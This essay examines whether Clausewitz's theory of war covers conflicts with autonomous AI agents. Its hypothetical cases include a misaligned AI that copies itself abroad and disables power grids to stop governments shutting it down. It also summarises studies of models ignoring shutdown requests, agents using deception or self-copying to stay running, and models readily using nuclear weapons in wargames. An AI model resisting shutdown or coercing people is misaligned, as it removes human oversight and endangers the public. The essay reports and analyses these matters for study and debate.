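# Clausewitz's theory of war and conflicts with autonomous AI agents

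## What Clausewitz meant by war, and the conflicts in question

Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831) was a Prussian general who fought against revolutionary France and Napoleon and then spent years writing a book about what war is. He was in combat at least twenty times and once took a bayonet wound to the head, according to Smith's *Clausewitz's Definition of War and its Limits* (2020). He died with the book unfinished. *On War* (*Vom Kriege*) was published in Berlin in three volumes between 1832 and 1834, and most military theorists still start from it, even if only to disagree. The American services began to study it seriously after the Vietnam War. The Naval War College adopted it as a key text in 1976, the Air War College in 1978 and the Army War College in 1981, according to Bassford's *Clausewitz and His Works*. Bassford adds that its ideas have often appeared in garbled form in American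 military writing. Two of them are familiar even to people who haven't read the book: war is force used to make an enemy do our will, and war continues politics by other means.

Clausewitz wrote when every party to a war was human. An AI agent is a software system that plans and acts towards a goal with little human direction. Such an agent might one day fight as a belligerent, meaning a party to the war on its own account, and it is unclear how his theory would then apply. The usual answer used to be that the question does not arise because AI is only a tool, a view Baptiste Alloui-Cros defended in *Military Strategy Magazine* in 2022. Compagnoni (2023), in *Will Artificial General Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, replied in the same journal that this holds for existing systems but may fail for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means an AI with human-like capabilities,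 once it is superintelligent and conscious. Work from 2025 and 2026 treats AI as a possible belligerent. Simon Goldstein analyses war between humans and AI as a failure to reach a bargain, and Ben Zweibelson wants a new theory of war to replace Clausewitz's.

### The definition

Clausewitz begins *On War* by describing war as a duel on a larger scale, rejecting the learned definitions of his day. He asks the reader to picture two wrestlers, each trying to throw the other so that he can resist no further. In section 2 of the opening chapter, he defines war as "an act of violence intended to compel our opponent to fulfil our will". This is J. J. Graham's 1873 translation, and the German word he translates as "violence", *Gewalt*, also means force.

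Each part of that sentence excludes something. Violence here means physical force, so even a ruinous tariff is not war. "Compel" means that the force has a purpose, which is to make the enemy do, give up or put up with what he otherwise would not. The opponent must also resist. Clausewitz writes that war is always a collision of two hostile bodies and never the action of a living power on an inanimate mass, because a side that merely endured would not be making war. Smith recalls Clausewitz's wry remark that a war really begins with the defender, who decides to fight when he could have surrendered.

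Clausewitz's definition of war does not mention hatred. He separates hostile feeling, the emotion of enmity, from hostile intention, the decision to harm an opponent, and bases his definition on intention because it is more general. Intention often occurs without much feeling, but he cannot conceive of even the wildest hatred without some hostile intention. But he does not think real wars can do without passion. He considers it a fallacy to imagine governments so rational that they would need no armies and could settle matters by comparing their strengths, in "a kind of algebraic action".

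Clausewitz's one-sentence definition of war does not mention states, and neither does his comparison of war to two wrestlers, but he plainly had states in mind. As Smith points out, his conception of war excludes murders, riots, gang fights and massacres. It requires a clash between major interests, which for Clausewitz are the interests of states, and fighters whom some organisation has recruited, armed and trained. A machine could satisfy the definition much more easily than it could satisfy these further assumptions.

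### Purpose, aim and means

The political purpose (*Zweck*) is what a belligerent wants the war to achieve, such as gaining a province or bringing down a hostile government. The military aim (*Ziel*) is the condition the fighting must bring about for the enemy to concede that purpose. The means (*Mittel*) is force. Purpose and aim sometimes coincide, as when an army conquers the province its government wants. When they differ, the aim must be an equivalent, valuable enough to exchange for the purpose when the two sides make peace.

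To connect the aim of war to its purpose, Clausewitz reasons that an enemy yields when his situation is more oppressive than the sacrifice demanded of him and he sees no prospect of improvement. The surest way to put him in that situation is to disarm him or place him under a real threat of being disarmed, so in pure theory the aim of all warfare is to disarm the enemy.

In pure theory, both sides then go to extremes, even if neither is angry. If one side uses force without restraint, the other must match it or lose. A side that has not yet overthrown its enemy may still be overthrown, so neither can safely stop. Each side also tries to exert more effort than the other's power to resist, which is the product of its available means and the strength of its will, and the other does the same.

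Real wars seldom go so far. Clausewitz says they would do so only if war were an isolated act with no history behind it, if one blow or several simultaneous blows decided it, and if the result were final, with no later politics to take into account. He argues that none of these conditions holds, because opponents know something of each other beforehand, a country cannot use its fortresses, population and allies all at once, and the loser often regards defeat as a passing evil. Smith observes that a nuclear exchange would look much like the war Clausewitz thought impossible, which is a reason not to assume that new technology will always leave these limits in place.

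Once the pull towards extremes weakens, the political purpose again becomes the measure of what to aim for and how hard to try. A belligerent who demands little can expect weaker resistance, and will give up sooner himself because he values the prize less. Clausewitz uses this to explain why real wars range from extermination to armies merely keeping watch. He adds that the same purpose can move one people to fury and leave another indifferent, so nobody can predict the likely effort from the purpose alone.

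### War as a continuation of politics

Section 24 contains Clausewitz's famous claim that war is a political instrument, a continuation of political dealings by other means, and that only its means are peculiar to it. (The German word *Politik* covers both a government's policy and politics at large.) He means that policy continues to guide a war after starting it. He rejects the view that policy has no further influence once war begins, as if war were a mine that can only explode in the direction someone prepared for it. Real war, he argues, comes in pulses and lasts long enough for a guiding intelligence to change its course. The political purpose is "no despotic lawgiver", since it must adapt to what the available means can do, but it remains the first consideration throughout.

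In Book VIII, in the abridged text on Bibliomania, Clausewitz grants that the political point of view could end when war begins, but only in wars of life and death fought from pure hatred. He thought actual wars were not like that.

It is unclear whether Clausewitz is describing war or giving advice. Smith reads him as giving advice: governments ought to treat war as an instrument of policy, whether or not they manage to. Parts of the text support this reading, such as Clausewitz's scorn for cabinets that ask soldiers for a "purely military" plan. But in section 27 of the opening chapter, Clausewitz also insists that we must regard war as a political instrument under all circumstances or find ourselves in opposition to all military history, which is a claim about what wars have been. The difference matters for AI because a war that no policy directed would refute the description but not the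 advice.

As part of the same argument, Clausewitz likens war in Book VIII, chapter 6B, to another form of speech or writing in which people express their political thoughts. *Logic and Grammar* (The Strategy Bridge, 2020) quotes his next line as "Its grammar, indeed, may be its own, but not its logic." Fighting has its own rules, such as those about surprise or supply, but they do not determine what a war is for. A government that does not know these rules will give orders that defeat its own intentions, much as someone with a poor command of a foreign language says things he does not mean.

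The historian Russell Weigley doubted that the logic of policy and the grammar of war stay so separate. In a passage quoted in Military Strategy Magazine, he argued that nations in the world wars let operational and tactical feasibility dictate policy, so that the means determined the ends. Clausewitz held that when policy harms a war, the fault lies in the policy, so he could reply that a government that lets its general staff pick its goals has a bad policy. This defends his claim that policy should direct war, but does little to show that it actually does. In the same terms, software that planned campaigns superbly would have mastered the grammar of war, but people disagree about whether it could supply the logic.

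The opening chapter ends with what Clausewitz calls a "wonderful trinity" of tendencies present in every war. The first is violence, hatred and enmity, which he likens to blind instinct. The second is the play of chance and probability, which gives scope to courage and talent. The third is war's subordination to policy, which makes it subject to reason. He associates passion mainly with the people, chance with the commander and his army, and policy with the government, but the trinity consists of the tendencies themselves rather than these human groups. The proportions of the three tendencies vary from one war to the next. Clausewitz thought that a theory that ignored any of them, or fixed the relation between them, would contradict reality so badly that we could discard it for that reason alone.

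### Five cases

Arguments about AI and war become confused when one author means a fleet of drones and another means a machine that its owners no longer control. Five hypothetical cases distinguish such situations.

1. AI forces serving a state's policy. A government sends autonomous drones to drive a neighbour's army out of a disputed province, and the drones choose their own routes and targets. The government set the purpose, and it can recall the drones when the neighbour gives up the province.
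2. AI forces that fight on after the human purpose has gone. Two states' automated defence networks are exchanging strikes when both governments collapse. Nobody remains who wants anything from the war, yet each network continues to carry out its last orders.
3. A misaligned AI against humans, where "misaligned" means that the system pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. Such a system copies itself to data centres in several countries and predicts that humans will try to shut it down. It disables power grids, one after another, to force governments to leave it running.
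4. AI systems against each other for their own ends. Two systems that answer to no human each seek control of the same computing capacity. Each sabotages the other's machines until one gives way.
5. Mass harm by an AI with no aim towards anyone. A system that runs a chemical works pursues higher output by a process that poisons the surrounding region and kills thousands. The deaths do nothing for its goal, and it demands nothing of the people who die.

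The examples use verbs such as "seek" and "demand", and a critic may deny that software does either in the sense Clausewitz's definition requires. The examples describe how the conflict would look from outside and do not settle whether the critic is right.

Few people dispute case 1, so it can serve as a baseline. A government supplies the purpose, another government resists, and the AI is one of the means, as gunpowder was for Clausewitz. He thought that the steady improvement of firearms had not changed the tendency to destroy the adversary, which is fundamental to war. Even Compagnoni, who suspects that AGI could change the nature of war, concedes that the systems available when he wrote probably would not. It is still an open question how much control policy would keep over a war of this kind. Compagnoni worries that a superintelligent but unconscious system in human hands could speed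 up escalation, and so reduce policy's role once the fighting had started.

Each of the other cases lacks some feature of war as Clausewitz described it. Defence networks that outlast their governments still use violence and meet resistance, but they no longer serve a policy. A misaligned AI replaces one human belligerent, and two rival AI systems replace both. At the chemical works, nobody is trying to compel anyone.

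### Three questions

Asking whether Clausewitz "still applies" to these conflicts can mean asking whether the word "war" fits them, whether his claims about war would be true of them, or whether his theory would help anyone understand or conduct them. Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others.

Whether to call these conflicts "war" is the least deep of the three questions, though the most disputed. Smith holds that no definition of war is the correct one, and that we should judge each by how well it serves our purpose. Until the Second World War, people generally used the word only for conflicts between states or state-like entities. Afterwards they applied it more and more widely, and they could extend it to conflicts with AI systems. That choice of vocabulary would not show that such a conflict had a political purpose or a tendency to escalate.

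Compagnoni asks first whether a conflict with AGIs would be war at all, and then, as a separate question, whether AGI would change war's nature. He thinks conflict with and between superintelligent, conscious AGIs might be a new kind of interaction with its own nature, which would leave the nature of war unchanged. But he thinks the nature of war could change if such a system took part in a human war.

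Clausewitz's definition of war in section 2 requires force, a will and an opponent. He then argues that war is political, based on how communities go to war and how their wars run. If the definition itself required a political purpose, a conflict without one would not count as war, and nothing could count against his claims about war's political character. Because it doesn't, a conflict with an AI might meet the definition and falsify those claims. The attack on the power grids looks like a candidate.

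Clausewitz said that the first and most decisive judgement a statesman or general makes is to recognise what kind of war he is entering, and not to mistake it for something it cannot be. Antulio Echevarria, whose essay opens Military Strategy Magazine's *The Continuing Relevance of Clausewitz* (2021), complains that scholars have neglected this "supreme question" in favour of the primacy of policy. A theory can be useful for this judgement without being true of the case at hand. A government whose power grid was under attack would benefit from asking what the attacker was after and what it would settle for, even if the answer resembled no politics humans have practised. Conversely, everything Clausewitz wrote might hold for two AI systems fighting over computing capacity, yet help no human if the fight ended before anyone could act on the knowledge. The theory could also harm a state that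 mistook the poisoning from the chemical works for an act of war, because the state would look for an enemy to disarm or bargain with while the plant kept running.

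## The argument that war needs a human political purpose

One answer to the harder of these cases is that they would not be wars at all. An AI that disabled power grids might do as much damage as an army, but on this view it would be no more at war than an earthquake is, and Clausewitz's theory could not fail in a case it never covered. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. War is an instrument of policy.
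2. Only human communities have policies.
3. Some conflicts involving AI would serve no human policy.
4. Therefore those conflicts would not be war in Clausewitz's sense.

Clausewitz offers the first premise as a generalisation about how communities come to fight, although it looks like a definition. He writes in section 23 of his opening chapter that the war of a community always starts from a political condition, and that a political motive calls it forth. The exclusion argument relies on the stronger claim that fighting which serves no policy is not war. Even if wars have so far always served policies, a conflict that served none could be the first exception, just as the first ship to sail without a crew was still a ship. The premise is weaker still if Smith is right that Clausewitz was advising governments to treat war as an instrument, because a war that ignored the advice would still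 be a war.

Clausewitz's usage also counts against treating the premise as a definition. He writes of wars fought by peoples he calls savages, who he thought were guided more by feeling than by understanding, and Smith takes him to mean that they fought without political purpose. Clausewitz may have used "policy" loosely enough to cover whatever such peoples wanted from a war, but that sense of the word might also cover an AI's goals.

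Some critics argue that even human wars do not need a political purpose. The military historian John Keegan, whom Smith quotes, held that communities fight instinctively, for the tribe or for religion, or because fighting is their way of life. His view would not extend war to machines, however, since he traces it to "the most secret places of the human heart".

The second premise could be a claim about history or a definition. As a claim about history, it is hard to dispute, unless the group violence of some other animals is a rudimentary exception. As a definition, it makes "policy" mean what human communities decide, so an AI could not have a policy whatever it did. Clausewitz plainly took human communities for granted, and called war part of man's social existence. But in section 26 he describes policy as the intelligence of the personified state, and a state is an organisation of people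 rather than a person. He never had to ask whether an organisation without people could have such an intelligence.

More recently, de Roucy-Rochegonde (2026), in *L’Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?*, treats war as an act of human will. She holds that a machine, by construction, cannot act intentionally on itself, on others or on its surroundings. She gives no argument that this limit comes from how machines are built, although cases 3 and 4 depend on whether it does.

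The third premise is a claim about what could happen. Case 4 illustrates it best, because neither of the two AI systems fighting over computing capacity answers to a human.

### AI as a tool, and the exception for AGI

Alloui-Cros (2022), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Change the Nature of War?*, argues that war remains human by comparing AI with earlier inventions. Gunpowder and nuclear weapons changed how people fought without making politics, passion or uncertainty matter less. He thinks the Cuban missile crisis showed that nuclear weapons made human judgement more important. Automation isn't new either, since a landmine explodes without anyone's intervention. Unlike these weapons, AI can also help with decisions. He compares this help to that of AlphaZero, a program whose games gave top chess players new ideas that they used in their own play. A strategist could similarly take suggestions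 from a machine and still make the choice.

He then argues that machines cannot grasp some parts of war. He writes that dissent is the first act of war and that AI cannot conceive of it. He also considers morale and the will to resist the most crucial factors in war, and says AI "cannot compute" them.

It is unclear whether he means that AI cannot predict an enemy's will to resist or that it cannot have such a will. His own evidence counts against the first claim. He mentions Cicero, a Meta system that performed at the top level in *Diplomacy*, a board game that consists almost entirely of negotiation and psychology. A program that negotiates well can presumably estimate what the other players will tolerate. The second claim would matter a great deal for case 3, because a system with no will to resist could not be a belligerent, but he asserts it without argument.

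Alloui-Cros also says we cannot delegate war, and illustrates the danger with an episode of *Star Trek*. Two planets fight by computer simulation and execute the citizens it counts as casualties. The war has lasted 500 years because nobody sees its horrors, so nobody has a reason to stop it. This is a good argument that people should not hand war over to machines, but it does not show that they can't, since both planets in the story have done so.

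His conclusion that AI does not change the nature of war depends on humans remaining in control and being able to choose whether to follow the machine's proposals. But he also writes that an enemy can learn to predict and exploit a rigid system, while a more flexible one reduces human control and fails more often. An army that wants its machines to be unpredictable therefore has a reason to give up some of that control. His argument is reasonable for case 1, where humans keep control, but he says little about the cases that begin when they lose it.

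Compagnoni replied in the spring of 2023. He read Alloui-Cros as arguing that AI is a tool that speeds things up but cannot make complex decisions, that it carries human biases and works on human problems, and that people will always have a choice about the course of a war. He thought these claims were probably right for narrow systems, but objected that they left out an AGI far beyond human comprehension. He borrowed the term "singularity" from the writer Vernor Vinge, who used it for the point where our existing models of the world stop working.

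For Compagnoni, an AGI reaches that point when it is both conscious and superintelligent, meaning that it greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. He first tests such a system against the definition of war, which he divides into violence, purpose and a social relation between communities, and then against the trinity. He concludes that in extreme cases one or two of the trinity's tendencies might collapse, and that passion might be the one left. Alloui-Cros had also called war first and foremost the realm of passions, but he thought that AI could never handle "the affairs of the heart". Compagnoni proposes expanding Clausewitz's theory with an "On AGI-War", which would supplement Clausewitz without replacing him, much as the strategist Bernard Brodie thought a book on thermonuclear war had done.

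The two authors disagree less than their titles suggest, because they are mostly writing about different kinds of machines. The historian Hew Strachan (2026) makes a similar exception for general AI. He writes in *War and Technology* that new technology has historically changed how armies fight without overturning the principles of war, but that the prospect of general AI is among the developments that may now amount to an actual revolution.

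However, Compagnoni's two conditions leave out systems that plan and adapt without being conscious. He links intention to consciousness, so he would not count such a system as a belligerent, and if it turned violent he would call the result an "unnatural disaster". The AI in case 3 might be such a system.

### When the definition does all the work

Compagnoni suggests that a conflict with AGIs would have a nature of its own. If so, it would leave the nature of war unchanged, and Alloui-Cros could say the same. But if "human" is part of the definition of war, nothing that machines do to each other could be evidence against a theory of war. The theory would survive case 4 only because the definition excludes that case, which would leave open whether the two systems would escalate, hold forces back, or stop once the fighting took more effort than the computing capacity was worth.

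A defender can reply that classifying things is often informative. For example, a government that knows it faces a flood builds dykes and does not try to negotiate. If human politics is what keeps wars limited and allows them to end in a settlement, then a definition of war that mentions humans marks a real difference.

That may be so, but then the informative claim is that conflicts without human politics lack those features, and this has to be shown for each case. In case 3 the system attacks the power grids so that governments will leave it running, which looks like a limited demand. In case 5 the chemical works makes no demands. The definition would put both cases outside war for the same reason, so it would not help a government decide whether to negotiate.

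### Is one political belligerent enough?

The third premise also does not clearly distinguish a war fought by an AI from a war fought against one. The governments in case 3 want to keep the power to switch the system off, which is a political purpose in the ordinary sense. Legislatures could debate it, and generals could fail to serve it. The conflict therefore serves a human policy on one side, and the argument excludes it from being a war only if war requires a human policy on both sides.

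Clausewitz gives some support for requiring a political purpose on both sides. In section 11 he says that the political purpose can measure the effort of a war only in relation to both belligerent states. Smith takes him to hold that the decision to use force must be mutual and that each side has ends of its own. Smith also suggests that Clausewitz might have recognised a modern insurgency as war if the insurgents had a clear political objective, such as independence, and some central control over their violence.

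However, the definition in section 2 mentions only our will and the opponent's submission to it, not what the opponent is fighting for. Force and hostile intention might have to be mutual even if policy does not. Clausewitz thought war really begins with the defender, who may want only to be left alone. An AI that wanted only to keep running would be similar.

Clausewitz's advice is useful even if only one side has a political purpose, because a government fighting an AI can still ask what its own aim is, how much that aim is worth, and whether its operations serve it. But his explanation of why real wars stay limited requires both sides to have such a purpose, because modest demands meet weak resistance only if the enemy adjusts its effort to what is at stake.

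Suppose that a government demands only that the system in case 3 leave one data centre, but the system fights back with everything it has, because any loss of computing power makes it less likely to achieve its goal. The government must then match that effort or lose, so the conflict escalates as in Clausewitz's pure theory, however modest the government's purpose. An AI that adjusted its effort to the stakes would restore the limits on escalation, whether or not anyone called its goals political.

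Case 2 raises a similar problem about time. Both governments had policies when their war began, but neither has one now. If war needs a current policy, this one ended when the second government fell, even though the strikes continued and nobody under them would have noticed a change. If the original purpose is enough, the automated networks are continuing the war, much as a mine might explode after the person who laid it has died. Clausewitz rejected the comparison of war to a mine because people can still direct a war after it begins, but in case 2 nobody is left to do so.

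### Who does the directing

In *Will War's Nature Change in the Seventh Military Revolution?* (winter 2017–18), Hoffman, a retired US Marine officer, predicted that war would remain politically directed violence even with intelligent machines at every level. He regarded autonomy as the seventh in a series of military revolutions that began with the Westphalian state system, and worked through its likely effects on each part of the trinity.

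On passion, Hoffman expected the public to feel less involved in wars fought by robots. Governments could then more easily start wars over minor interests and prolong them. In a 1970 passage that de Roucy-Rochegonde quotes, Hannah Arendt imagined an extreme version of this, in which an army of robots might let one man destroy anyone he chose by pressing a button. Such a conflict would have a human purpose but would hardly express a community's policy, so under the second premise of the exclusion argument, it too might not count as war.

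On chance, Hoffman thought machines would remove some of the friction caused by tiredness and fear but add new kinds, through mechanical failure and through systems that learn to behave in ways nobody intended. He expected commanders to rely on AI to help them read a battle quickly, an ability Clausewitz prized in generals, but did not expect software to replace their judgement entirely.

Hoffman is less confident about policy than his conclusion suggests. Cyber and hypersonic missile attacks leave so little time that leaders have to authorise responses in advance. He asks whether advance authorisation delegates political direction to machines, weakens it or eliminates it, and whether that would change the nature of war. He also lists degraded political control as a possible effect if self-learning robots act independently.

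Hoffman still predicts that war will remain an instrument of policy, provided that people direct it, program the machines, put them into service and keep them running. But people can do some of these things without the others. In case 3, people wrote the code and may still be maintaining some of the machines, though none of them directs the attack. Only human direction of the war gives a reason to expect that the violence will serve a policy, and once that is assumed, the conclusion follows almost automatically.

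The rest of the argument is a forecast that people will go on directing wars. Hoffman expected autonomy to bring the greatest gains by helping human decision-makers, not by replacing them, so he foresaw people and machines working together. He left more room for change in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Squaring Clausewitz’s Trinity in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* (2019), where he called the nature of war largely enduring but not immutable and suggested that in some decades AI might deserve recognition as a new element in war.

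Human direction can also weaken while people remain formally in charge. De Roucy-Rochegonde reports that Israeli operators had only tens of seconds to approve each target proposed by a program called Lavender. In the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in February and March 2026, the attackers used a system called Maven to hit more than 900 targets in twelve hours. On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed 168 people, most of them schoolgirls. Amnesty International attributed the strike to out-of-date intelligence. De Roucy-Rochegonde concludes that AI does change the nature of war, because it changes the people who wage it, reducing their will to approving what a system proposes.

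Her evidence about targets supports a narrower claim, that people are losing judgement over the means of war. Governments still decided to attack Iran and could have called the campaign off. She notes that those who believe war's nature is constant insist that AI plays no part in the political choice to use force, but that may change. *Computer says, “war”* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) introduces a journal special issue on AI and the decision to go to war. If leaders came to accept a system's advice to start a war as readily as operators accept the targets it suggests, a human would still formally direct the war, but the reasons for fighting would have come from software.

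## Whether an AI system can have a purpose and be hostile

Under Clausewitz's definition, a belligerent uses force to make an opponent do its will. It must therefore have a goal and use violence to influence someone else's choices. A landslide meets neither condition. A heat-seeking missile has a goal of a sort, since it steers towards an engine, but it would fly the same course if the pilot offered to surrender. The system in case 3 seems to meet both conditions, because it attacks power grids to change what governments do and would presumably stop if they gave in.

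### Two standards

Some writers require more than this behaviour before they attribute a purpose to an AI system. Compagnoni ties intention to consciousness and also requires an AGI to have chosen its purpose freely. Violence without such a purpose would be an "unnatural disaster", like the collapse of a dam, rather than a war.

Compagnoni doubts that a machine would easily meet this standard. Without bodily experience or biological drives, an AI might not distinguish itself from its surroundings or care what happened to itself. He sees one possible source of purpose in the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's suggestion that free will has its roots in a primitive defence mechanism for resisting compulsion. If Minsky was right, Compagnoni reasons, a conscious AI would at least try to defend itself.

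In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with humanity's, can reason strategically, and have roughly human-level power. He uses these features, which do not include consciousness, to identify the systems his bargaining model of war covers. Strategic reasoning here means predicting what other agents will decide and planning accordingly. He argues that much weaker systems would pose little risk, while much stronger ones would not need strategy, just as a person doesn't need it to step on an ant-hill. He defines war broadly, as large-scale, violent and sustained conflict "fought for the sake of achieving some goal". Having a purpose does not depend much on power, since people who lost a hopeless rebellion may have known exactly what they wanted.

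Case 3 meets Goldstein's standard. The system's goal conflicts with the governments' wish to be able to switch it off, and it chose to attack the power grids by predicting how the governments would respond. Compagnoni's answer depends on whether the system is conscious, which nobody could establish by watching the attack. He concedes that philosophers disagree even about what consciousness is. On his standard, one attack could count as war and another as a disaster even if both systems disabled the same grids, made the same demand and accepted the same terms.

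The automated defence networks in case 2 fail Compagnoni's standard, because their purposes came from governments that no longer exist. In a 2016 essay for Defence in Depth, Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, wrote that such a machine, without consciousness, would be an "unreflective executor" of whatever goals people set it. Whether the networks meet Goldstein's standard depends on how engineers built them. If each network just fires whenever its sensors detect a launch, they are more like two minefields than two armies. If each predicts the other's moves and plans around them, they reason strategically in pursuit of goals that perhaps no living person shares.

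The term "unnatural disaster" fits the chemical works in case 5 better than it fits any other case, but Goldstein's three features might not exclude this case. The system's pursuit of output conflicts with the lives of the people nearby, and a system able to run a large plant might well reason strategically about suppliers and competitors. His definition of war does exclude the case, because the system is not fighting anyone. Making the system conscious would not change this. If it knew about the deaths and carried on, we might blame it, but it would still not be using them to compel anybody.

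### Whether the definition needs consciousness

We can test whether Clausewitz's definition requires consciousness by supposing that one side has none and seeing which of his arguments fail. His argument that war tends towards extremes still holds, because an enemy without consciousness can disarm you if it has kept its weapons. His account of surrender also holds. He says that the enemy's situation must become "oppressive", which suggests a feeling, but his argument only requires an enemy that can compare two outcomes and choose the less bad one, as planning software can.

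A passage in Book II of *On War* seems to require more. Clausewitz says there that activity in war is never directed solely against matter, but also against "the intelligent force which gives life to this matter". He is criticizing theorists who reduced war to supply tables and geometry, partly because they considered only one side's activity. Software that reacted to a geometrical plan could upset it as thoroughly as a general could. Clausewitz then turns to fear and courage, which do seem to need consciousness. He writes that danger acts on the feelings, and that courage is itself a feeling, whose effects nobody can measure in advance. Much of what *On War* says about soldiers' minds would therefore not describe an unconscious belligerent, though the definition could still cover one.

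Compagnoni could reply that only a conscious being has a will and add, surely correctly, that Clausewitz never imagined a will without consciousness. But defining "will" to require consciousness has the same drawback as defining war to require humans, because neither definition helps a government predict how the system in case 3 will behave. Consciousness may matter a great deal for other reasons, such as whether destroying the system would wrong it.

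The requirement of free choice is harder to defend. If a purpose is freely chosen only when nothing outside the chooser caused it, human belligerents don't meet the requirement either, since their upbringing and biology shape what they want. If free choice only means that nobody else imposed the purpose, a misaligned AI could meet the requirement without being conscious, because its makers did not intend its goals and would reject them.

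### How a system could acquire ends nobody gave it

A machine could have a goal its makers never gave it. Goldstein explains that modern AI systems learn goals through training that rewards some behaviours and not others, rather than simply having goals written in by engineers, and that engineers cannot easily inspect what the systems have learned.

Sometimes the reward itself is wrong, which researchers call a misspecified reward. Suppose the engineers at the chemical works reward the system for each tonne of product and forget to subtract anything for harm to the neighbours. Training will then favour whatever raises output, including a poisonous process, and case 5 can follow without any component breaking down. Goldstein mentions that Google DeepMind keeps lists of various types of documented alignment failures, with almost 100 entries.

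A reward that works well in training can also produce a goal that generalises wrongly. Suppose engineers train a system to keep a data centre running, and nobody wants to turn the centre off during training. "Keep it running" and "keep it running while the operators want it" then earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either goal. The two goals lead to different behaviour only when an operator tries to turn the centre off.

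A third source of unintended ends, instrumental convergence, does not depend on any particular goal. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, whom Goldstein cites, argued that more power and resources help with almost any goal, and that a system usually cannot achieve its goal once someone has switched it off. A system built to prove theorems would have the same reason to protect its power supply as one built to sell shoes. Payne similarly expected, in his 2016 essay, that an AGI would have to preserve its autonomy to carry out its mission. A system would not need to be conscious or reflect on its goals to acquire the additional goal of preserving itself.

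This makes it harder to say what the system in case 3 is fighting for. It demands to be left running, but it may value running only as a means to some other goal. Governments could meet the demand and still not know what that goal is. Human belligerents also hide their goals, but their enemies can usually guess at them from long experience with other humans.

### How far existing systems show this

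Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties that could help a system escape human control. Three of them independently rated whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, covered it fully, and gave results likely to hold outside the experiment. They judged goal misgeneralisation, self-preservation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) each to be "weakly plausible", a label that describes the direction and quality of the evidence, not a probability. The two studies behind the reward hacking judgement found that models could, though rarely, progress from simple gaming of a task to tampering with the reward itself. None of the 19 studies rated highly on whether its results would carry over to real use.

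Uuk and colleagues also cast doubt on part of Goldstein's case that AI can already reason strategically. Goldstein writes that current language models show significant situational awareness, including knowing that they are AIs and what they can do. Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence leaned against this, partly because the tests do not separate self-knowledge from memorised facts. Their conclusion depends on how strictly one scores the studies. It is also out of date, because the review covers systems only up to mid-2025 and not those behind the AI attacks of 2026, such as the one on Hugging Face.

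*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven recent models would stop when told to in the middle of software tasks. The models failed to comply 0.8%, 3.6% and 1.4% of the time in three settings, and the highest rate for any one model in any setting was 11.7%. Some models continued even after confirming that the request was genuine. They gave reasons such as unfinished work or doubts about the sender's authority, but Biyani and colleagues warn that such explanations do not establish a motive. Doubts about authority probably mattered, because when the researchers removed the means of checking a request, every model disobeyed more often on at least one set of tasks.

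A model that ignores a request to stop because its work is unfinished behaves somewhat as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, but the cause may simply be that training rewarded finished work. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that in tests by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research, some agents used deception or pressure to stay in operation, and a few tried to copy themselves to another machine. Those tests resemble case 3 on a small scale, though researchers arranged the conditions. They do not show that current systems want to survive, but Clausewitz's definition does not require that, because it covers the use of force to get one's way whatever the reason for the aim.

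### Hostility without hatred

Clausewitz's definition rests on hostile intention, so a machine could be hostile in the sense it requires without hating anyone. In Book II, he writes that combat originally expresses hostile feeling, but that in large wars this often fades into "merely a hostile view", and soldiers usually have no personal grudge against the men opposite. National hatred takes the place of that grudge. Where that is missing too, the fighting itself creates hostile feeling, because a person who suffers violence wants revenge on whoever inflicted it sooner than on the superior who ordered it, a reaction Clausewitz calls "human, or animal if we will".

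If Clausewitz is right, people might come to hate an attacking machine more than whoever built or sent it, although he had human attackers in mind. He gives no reason to expect the machine to hate them in return.

Compagnoni suggests that an AGI might consider itself so precious that it saw any human activity as hostile. It would then live in constant "AI-fear", which he calls a hyper-rational passion very different from biological fear, and could develop both hostile feelings and hostile intentions. He adds that a dehumanised view of its enemies might make it easier for the AGI to exterminate them.

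It is hard to see how a passion could be hyper-rational. If AI-fear is an accurate estimate of danger plus a high value on survival, it is a calculation, and Clausewitz would place it nearer to policy than to passion. If it persists regardless of the evidence, it is more like a passion but hardly rational. The difference would matter to a government in case 3. A calculating system might stop attacking the grids if the government dismantled its means of shutting the system down, while a constantly fearful one would find something else to fear.

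Instrumental convergence could also produce hostile behaviour without fear or any other feeling towards people. A system that cannot reach its goal once switched off has a reason to treat anyone who could switch it off as a threat.

### Payne on machine motives

Payne has long argued that machine motives would not resemble ours. In his 2016 essay he traced human motives to bodies that evolved to survive and reproduce, and to the social life that made reproduction possible. An AGI would have no such history. Its chances of reproducing would not depend on its social status, so it would not need to guard its prestige or favour its kin. It might not need emotions either. He thought that animals use emotions to decide what deserves attention, whereas a machine could attend to many things at once. He feared a lack of empathy in such machines more than malice.

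According to Air University's review of his 2018 book, *Strategy, Evolution, and War*, Payne added that humans usually settle for a satisfactory result, whereas machines would look for the best one. If so, a machine might never start a war over an insult, but it might refuse a peace that a tired human government would accept.

Language models make this contrast less sharp. Payne writes in *Will machines make strategy?* (Engelsberg Ideas) that the models do not feel and did not evolve, and he is sure they are not conscious. But he thinks they have absorbed some human psychology from the language they learned. He cites a study in which anxious wording made a model's later judgements more biased, much as anxiety might affect a person's.

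Payne's own experiment gives mixed support to his earlier view. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, since replaced by newer ones, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. They mostly discussed the weapons as instruments, and even GPT-5.2, which tried to limit its strikes to military targets, never expressed horror. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis. He also acknowledges that human restraint may be weaker than it looks, since it has faced few such tests.

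However, the models did express concern about prestige. They wrote about credibility and the danger of looking weak, and one expressed fear for its "personal legacy". None ever chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when losing. They were playing national leaders, so these concerns may come from the role rather than the model.

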